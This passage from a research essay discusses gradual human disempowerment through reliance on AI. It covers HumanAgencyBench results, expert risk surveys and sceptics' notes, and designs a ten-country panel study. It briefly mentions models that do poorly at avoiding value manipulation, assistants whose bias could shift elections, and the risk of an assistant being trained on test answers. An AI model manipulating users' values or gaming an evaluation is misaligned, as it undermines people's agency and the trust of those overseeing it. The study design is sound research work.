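Researchers can also test the assistants instead of the people. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 AI models simulated requests and scored six behaviours, including whether they ask clarifying questions, encourage learning and leave important decisions to the user. Support for human agency was generally low to moderate. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, a weakness that a single total score would hide.

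Such a test can give a warning on the day a company releases a model, before anyone has had time to lose a skill. But it can't show how people respond. For example, an assistant may get full marks for guiding a student who asks for guidance, but a student using it may ask only for the answer. Sturgeon and colleagues themselves discourage treating the score as an objective measure of agency or as a target.

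### From individuals to institutions, and back

Every signal that describes individuals could look reassuring while people lose much of their influence. In a hypothetical country, everyone does very well on unaided tests and nurses can do their whole job without AI, but hospitals no longer need most of them. When the nurses strike over pay, the hospitals stay open and the government ignores the strike. To detect this loss of influence, researchers would have to measure how institutions respond to people, for example how often strikes lead to concessions, or what share of government revenue comes from taxes on wages.

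Even if hardly anyone in a country could judge a medical or legal question without an assistant, people there could still vote for a law that guarantees an appeal to a human judge, and remove a government that refused to pass one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise holds that dependence need not produce disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues similarly don't regard deference as a problem in itself. Children defer to their parents, and most patients defer to their surgeons.

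Governments in many democracies take great care not to upset pensioners, although most pensioners no longer work. This suggests that votes and law can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that the institutions protecting pensioners arose when governments needed nearly everyone. Nobody has seen what happens to voting rights when a state can manage without almost all of its citizens.

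Votes also protect people less if voters can't tell what a government is doing. If most people form their political views with the help of the same two or three assistants, a bias in those assistants could shift an election without anyone losing the right to vote. But if assistants explain the news accurately and work in their users' interests, people who depend on them might have more influence than they do now. The effect of dependence therefore varies with how the assistants behave, which is a good reason to test them in every wave.

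Researchers could also test directly whether individual reliance on AI weakens people's influence over institutions. For example, if benefits offices introduce AI at different times, researchers could measure how well staff catch errors, and then how many valid complaints lead to a correction. If complaints succeed less often after AI arrives, and the fall is largest where staff have become worst at catching errors, that would be evidence of this effect. If complaints succeed just as often, the link would look weak, at least for offices of this kind.

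### Sceptics of the thesis

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, accepts that people may stop earning wages but doubts that they would all lose power. Some people would still own capital, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it. AI might produce most culture, but people with money would still decide what to buy. The leaders of powerful states and AI companies would have strong reasons to avoid losing control, and truthful AI advisers could warn them.

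All this assumes that AI is well aligned, meaning it reliably acts as people intend. On that assumption, the notes rate scenarios in which everyone loses power about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. They readily acknowledge, however, that most people could lose influence while a few owners and officials keep theirs. That would hardly be better for most people, and national averages could hide it. If a rich tenth of the population can always reach a human official while everyone else is losing that ability, researchers need to report the two groups separately.

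The notes also argue that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. If that is right, a rising share of decisions made without human review isn't a warning sign by itself, but it becomes one if people can no longer get bad decisions corrected, or couldn't go back to making the decisions themselves if the AI turned out to be less well aligned than they thought.

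Even a sceptic who objects that a gradual problem leaves time to respond has a reason to collect baselines now, because people can respond to problems as they emerge only if somebody is already measuring them. Designing remedies may be able to wait until people understand the problem better.

Experts on AI risk seem divided about how much reliance matters. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in a Delphi study, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated 24 risks for the next five years. "Overreliance and unsafe use" came eighth when they chose the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th for expected severity. Power centralisation ranked near the top on both. Nearly a quarter of the experts chose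 it as one of their three top concerns, and those who rated its severity gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments took no new measures.

Part of the gap for overreliance may arise because all the experts could choose any risk as a top concern, but only those who knew a risk well rated its severity. The severity scale may also suit sudden disasters better than slow change, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. It defined catastrophic harm by examples such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, which are easier to imagine resulting from a cyberattack than from a gradual decline in judgement.

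The experts may also have been more worried than most people in their field, because those who volunteer for a study of AI risk are probably not typical. Almost 80% of the experts came from Europe or North America. The study is therefore weak evidence about how likely gradual disempowerment is, and its five-year horizon would miss most of a process that took decades. One expert chose loss of human agency as a top concern because they expected people to neglect it over the next five years, even though "all the leverage for avoiding the worst case scenarios" might fall within that period.

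## A worked design for a ten-country study

Suppose several universities had money for one large study of reliance on AI, starting in autumn 2027. The design below is one way to spend it, though other choices would be defensible. The team would follow the same people in ten countries for five years, question new people every year, test some participants without AI, and run separate experiments.

The nearest existing model is the European Social Survey's series of CRONOS panels, the latest of which includes questions about AI. CESSDA (2026), a consortium of European data archives, reports that the share of people who used AI for tasks such as writing text at least several times a month ranged from about 17% in Hungary to 31% in Austria. About one in four people said they would be comfortable letting AI handle the administrative part of their job. But CRONOS covers only European countries,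 and its questionnaires can't measure what people can do unaided.

### Choosing the countries

| Country | Income | Main survey languages | EU rules apply | Particular reason to include it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | High | Estonian, Russian | Yes | National programme of AI in schools |
| Germany | High | German | Yes | Large country now joining CRONOS |
| Portugal | High | Portuguese | Yes | Shares a language with Brazil |
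| United Kingdom | High | English | No | Already in CRONOS |
| United States | High | English, Spanish | No | Earlier panels of AI users for comparison |
| Japan | High | Japanese | No | Willingness to rely on AI halved in two years |
| Brazil | Middle | Portuguese | No | Shares a language with Portugal |
| Malaysia | Middle | Malay, Chinese, Tamil, English | No | Limited number of free AI subscriptions |
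| India | Lower | Hindi, English and several others | No | High reported use, measured mostly among graduates |
| Nigeria | Lower | English, Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo | No | High reported use, but little use of Claude per person |

Oksanen and colleagues chose their 12 countries in a similar way, to cover different cultures and levels of digital infrastructure. The four European countries are the easiest to start with. Portugal and the United Kingdom have taken part in two CRONOS panels, and Estonia helped pilot the first. ISER, a research institute at the University of Essex, reports that Germany is joining under a project that began in June 2026. A purely European study would be cheaper, but it would leave out the countries where doctors and teachers are scarcest and where people may have the fewest alternatives to an assistant.

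Malta's small population is a drawback, although its free subscriptions for everyone also make it tempting. The team would probably have to approach more than 10,000 people to fill the panel, about 2% of the Maltese population. Many participants would know each other, and the yearly new samples would need thousands more people.

### Who takes part, and how often

| Part of the study | People in each country | What they do |
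|---|---|---|
| Main panel | 2,320 at the start, about 1,000 at the end | A 30-minute questionnaire every autumn, six in all, and five minutes in each of the other quarters |
| Held-back group | 400 | Questions on other subjects until the third autumn, then the AI questions |
| Fresh sample | 1,000 new people every year from the second autumn | The same 30-minute questionnaire |
| Unaided tests | 930 of the main panel, about 400 at the end | A supervised test in person every autumn |
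| Shared records | Panel members who agree | Counts from their own AI conversations, once a year |
| Weeks without AI | 300 of each fresh sample | Two weeks or one day without assistants |

This comes to 7,720 people in each country, or 77,200 altogether.

CESSDA reports that CRONOS-3 panellists answered 90 questions in about 30 minutes, for an unconditional €5 or £5. The team could use 60 questions as a fixed core and change the other 30 each year. The core would cover what people did the last time they needed to know something, whether they checked the answer, and how much they trust their assistant. The short quarterly questionnaires would repeat a few of these questions so the team could tell whether a change began before or after a new product appeared. A ban as short as Italy's could still fall entirely between two questionnaires, so the team should keep a five-minute one ready in every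 language and send it out within days of a ban or a long outage.

CRONOS takes only adults, because minors need a parent's consent and the organisers were wary of paying them. The team would have to deal with both problems, because its study would start at age 15 to include teenagers, the people most likely never to acquire a skill. It would also invite each year's new 15-year-olds and first-time AI users from the fresh samples to join the panel. People who are not online would answer on paper or to an interviewer.

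The tests take place in person partly to keep participants from using AI. Jessop, Sommer and colleagues (2019) also warn in *Blueprint for comparative web panel* that cognitive tests and requests for permission to link records are harder without an interviewer. The person who supervises Ana's test can explain what her conversation records would show and ask whether she wants to share them.

The experiments use the fresh samples because asking panel members to give up AI could alter the trend the panel is meant to measure. If half of 3,000 participants across the ten countries gave up AI for two weeks, the team could detect an effect of about 0.08 standard deviations on an outcome such as loneliness.

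Offering free subscriptions at random would be much harder. If an offer raised regular use by 20 percentage points, the team would need about 5,000 people in each group to detect a loss of 0.2 standard deviations among those who took it up, even if it also tested everyone beforehand. One year's fresh samples would provide enough people only if nobody dropped out, and everyone would have to take two supervised tests. It makes more sense to run this experiment only where a government has more applicants than subscriptions and agrees to draw lots, as Malaysia's could.

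### How small a change the team could detect

Suppose the team rescales reliance so that its standard deviation is 1, and people's scores in the first and last waves have a correlation of 0.6. If 1,000 people complete both waves, the standard error of their average change is

√(2 × (1 − 0.6) / 1,000) = 0.028.

A change must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.08, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. The standard error of the difference between two countries' changes is √2 times as large.

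| What the team estimates | People in each country | Standard error | Smallest change it would usually detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reliance in one country's panel | 1,000 | 0.028 | 0.08 |
| Difference between two countries in that change | 1,000 | 0.040 | 0.11 |
| Change in reliance between two fresh samples | 1,000 each year | 0.045 | 0.13 |
| Change in unaided performance in one country (correlation 0.7) | 400 | 0.039 | 0.11 |
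| Difference between two countries in that change | 400 | 0.055 | 0.15 |

Fresh samples would have to be two and a half times as large to match the panel's precision. These figures are slightly optimistic. Over five years the correlation might fall to 0.4, which would raise the first figure from 0.08 to 0.10. Weighting the panel to correct for dropout would also reduce precision. If weighting increased the variance by half, that alone would raise the first figure to 0.10.

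A steady loss of 0.03 a year would be too small to detect after one year but would add up to 0.15 after five. This is the main statistical reason to run a long study.

For 1,000 people to finish, 2,320 must start, assuming that 43% stay to the end, as in the Tübingen panel. Well-run household panels have kept a larger share over five years, so 43% is cautious for most of the ten countries, though it may not be for those where nobody has run such a panel before.

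Measured attrition also depends on whether the count starts when people agree to join or when they answer the first wave. *CROss-National Online Survey 2 (CRONOS-2) panel* (Bottoni, 2023), the user guide to the second CRONOS panel, gives response rates for everyone who had agreed to join. In Austria, 79.0% answered the first main wave and 78.8% the sixth. In Italy, only 41.5% answered the first and 33.1% the last, so most of the loss came before people had answered anything. To have 2,320 people complete the first wave, the team would need about 2,940 to agree at Austria's rate and 5,590 at Italy's. It should also keep some money in reserve in case a sample has to be replaced. In Hungary, recruitment and response were so poor that the organisers stopped and recruited a new sample by post.

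### What ten countries cannot show

Even if reliance rose more slowly in the three countries under EU rules than in the other seven, the study could not show that the rules caused the difference, however many people took part.

*Multilevel Modelling of Country Effects*, by Bryan and Jenkins, describes a two-step method that shows why. Researchers first estimate the change in each country, then relate the ten estimates to features of the countries, so the second step has a sample size of ten.

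Say that countries' changes differ by a standard deviation of 0.10 for reasons unrelated to regulation. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is then

√((0.10² + 0.028²) × (1/3 + 1/7)) = 0.072.

With so few countries, the team could also only roughly estimate how much countries normally differ, so a difference would have to be about 3.2 standard errors, or 0.23, to be detectable. Questioning a million people in each country would lower that threshold only to 0.22. Using 30 countries with the same split would lower it to 0.12.

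Even a difference of 0.23 would have explanations other than regulation. All three EU countries are rich and European, and one of them has put AI into its schools. If the team adjusted for income, language and roll-out as well as regulation, it would be estimating five numbers (including the average) from ten results.

Bryan and Jenkins simulated surveys of five to 100 countries, with 1,000 people in each. They conclude that researchers need at least 25 countries to study the effects of national characteristics, or 30 when the outcome is yes or no. With fewer countries, researchers too often find effects that do not exist. According to Damian, Meuleman and van Oorschot, in *Estimation of country-level effects in cross-national survey research using multilevel modelling*, recommendations range from 15 to 50 countries depending on the model, all above the ten in this design.

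Ten countries are still useful for testing whether an effect recurs in very different places. If two weeks without AI reduces loneliness in nine of them, the result probably doesn't depend on one country's habits. To study regulation, it is more promising to follow Bryan and Jenkins' advice and examine how national institutions work, for example by comparing the months before and after a rule changes within one country.

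### Translation, staff and money

The European Social Survey has coordinated research across many countries for more than two decades, and the team could copy much of its organisation. Under its guidelines, national teams translate a British English questionnaire into every language that at least 5% of the population speak as a first language. They then review the translation, settle disagreements, test the result on real people and document their decisions. In India the 5% rule would require several translations and still miss many people, so the Indian team might need a lower threshold.

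Jessop and colleagues recommend that a central team write and program the questionnaires, send them out and monitor the response in every country. National teams would translate, recruit, answer participants' calls and handle payments. This makes it less likely that the ten teams will end up running slightly different studies.

Jessop and colleagues estimate that the central work for seven waves in 12 countries over two years would take about 350 person-months. That is nearly 15 people working full-time, and keeping them for five years would take 875 person-months. ESRC's *UK National Coordinator and survey data collection for the European Social Survey*, a call from a British research funder, puts national work at about eight months of full-time work per two-year round. Four questionnaires a year, plus tests, would need more. One full-time coordinator per country would add 600 person-months.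 Supervising about 38,000 tests, at four a day, would take interviewers roughly another 530 person-months. The total is roughly 2,000 person-months, excluding interviews with people who are not online.

New participants cost far more than returning ones. Jessop and colleagues put the national cost of a panel at €1.13 per interview minute, or about €34 for half an hour, at 2019 prices and excluding recruitment. ESRC offers up to £2.31 million for two British rounds, each with an effective sample of at least 1,500 people. That is up to £770 per person, including national coordination. At that price, five fresh samples would cost £3.85 million in Britain alone. The team should therefore try to add its core questions to surveys that others already run.

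Members of the European Social Survey share its central costs through a basic fee and an amount based on GDP, and each pays for its own fieldwork, according to the European Social Survey's *Funding* page. If each country in this study paid for its own fieldwork, one budget cut in Nigeria could end the Nigerian data series. A common fund should pay for fieldwork in the poorer countries, much as a single funder paid for the first CRONOS panel and the early years of SHARE, a European study of ageing. Jessop and colleagues also advise against relying on a string of separate grants. All ten countries should have five years of funding secured before anyone recruits a participant.

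### Rules written before the first wave

In *pre-registration*, researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Here the team would also publish which results would count as alarming or reassuring. Otherwise, people could call the same decline a crisis or trivial, depending on what they had expected.

For unaided performance, the team might decide that a loss of 0.15 standard deviations over five years matters. That loss would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. The result is alarming if the estimated loss is at least 0.15 and its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. It is reassuring if the interval rules out a loss of 0.15. Any other result is inconclusive. The examples below show some possible results if 400 people finish the study.

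| Estimated change | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | −0.28 to −0.12 | Alarm |
| −0.10 | −0.18 to −0.02 | Undecided |
| −0.03 | −0.11 to +0.05 | Reassurance |

If performance really hadn't changed, the team would get a reassuring result about 97% of the time. If it had fallen by 0.20, the team would detect the decline about 90% of the time. If only 100 people finished, the team would get a reassuring result only half the time, even with no change in performance. A small study that finds no significant decline is therefore not good evidence of safety.

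A skill can decline for reasons other than AI, so the team could add a second condition for an alarm, that a comparable skill which assistants hardly help with has fallen by less than half as much. The team should also promise what it will do after an alarm, such as publishing within two months and repeating the test on new people within six. Hours of use and stated trust would have no threshold, because they are such weak evidence of whether people are losing anything.

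The rules should also cover changes to the questionnaire. The European Social Survey's *Call for Round 13 Rotating Module Design Teams* describes a core that stays identical from round to round, with up to 30 questions in each of two changing modules. The team could reword at most six of its 60 core questions a year, with half the sample still answering the old version. It should also split the sample when it changes how people answer. When the European Social Survey decided to replace interviewers with questionnaires that people fill in themselves, it used both methods in one round, each with half the sample, according to UKRI's *European Social Survey Round 12* (2026).

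### Withholding AI, and keeping companies at a distance

Taking AI away from someone for two weeks may be a minor nuisance or a serious harm. A blind person may use an assistant to read letters, and a migrant may use one to talk to her doctor. The team should exempt such uses and let anyone stop at any time without losing pay. Jessop and colleagues warn that payments over many waves can add up to financial pressure on poorer participants, so the team shouldn't pay the same sum in Nigeria and Japan. If subscriptions are assigned by lottery, people who miss out could receive one when the experiment ends.

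Tests can also reveal dangerous mistakes. If Ana watches a recording of a child struggling to breathe and judges that he is fine, the supervisor needs to tell her the right answer before leaving, even though this spoils that question for the next wave and may improve her score. The team would have to replace the question for her and accept some loss of precision.

AI companies can help with such a study, but they should not control it. OpenAI has worked with the University of Tartu and a Stanford group to develop measures for tracking learning over time, and they are studying these measures with nearly 20,000 Estonian students. The measures include automatic ratings of students' conversations and standard tests of abilities such as memory and critical thinking, which students take inside ChatGPT. The project may produce much better data on how students use ChatGPT than any survey could. But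 it would presumably lose track of students who switch to another company's assistant, and OpenAI helps decide what counts as good learning with a product it sells.

Companies could supply records that participants have agreed to share, but they would not pay for the study, choose its questions or see results before everyone else. The team would keep its test questions from the companies, because an assistant trained on the answers would make the error-catching test meaningless. Teenagers in the Estonian panel may well be in OpenAI's study too, so the team should ask them whether they are.

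Jessop and colleagues recommend free access to data for non-commercial users, and think the data can be released within two months of fieldwork. They would also have the study's own staff wait until then to publish findings, so that staff have no advantage over other researchers. But each wave makes participants easier to identify. For example, only one 62-year-old midwife in a small Estonian town may have changed jobs in 2029. The team could release most answers openly and let researchers analyse detailed histories only on a secure computer, and it should never release the text of anyone's conversations.

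### A version for a small budget

A team with much less money could keep only Germany, Portugal and the United Kingdom, and ask to add its questions to CRONOS. In the last wave of the second CRONOS panel, 379 people answered in Portugal and 472 in the United Kingdom. With 400 people completing the first and last waves in each country, the team would usually detect a change of 0.13 in one country and a difference of 0.18 between two countries. It could test 200 people per country in person at the beginning and end, and drop the quarterly questionnaires, the shared records and the experiments.

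This version drops every country outside Europe and everyone under 18. Without fresh samples and a held-back group, the team couldn't tell whether the panel had changed because of who left or because of repeated questioning. With 200 people tested, the study would have only about a 78% chance of a reassuring result even if nobody had lost any skill.

Adding questions to an established survey is another cheap option and can reach many more countries, but each round interviews new people, and the process is slow. The competition to design questions for the European Social Survey's fourteenth round closed to new entries in April 2026, and the data will not appear until 2030, according to MACIMIDE's *Call for proposals*. Running a whole survey is expensive. UKRI's *International Social Survey Programme 2025-2027 (invite only)* offers up to £970,000 for three years of that survey in Great Britain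 and Northern Ireland alone.

If money is even tighter, the unaided test is the part to keep, because nobody can go back later to measure what people could do in 2027. A single university could test 400 local teenagers and adults that year, ask them what they count as using AI, and get their permission to retest them. It could look for the money for the retest later.
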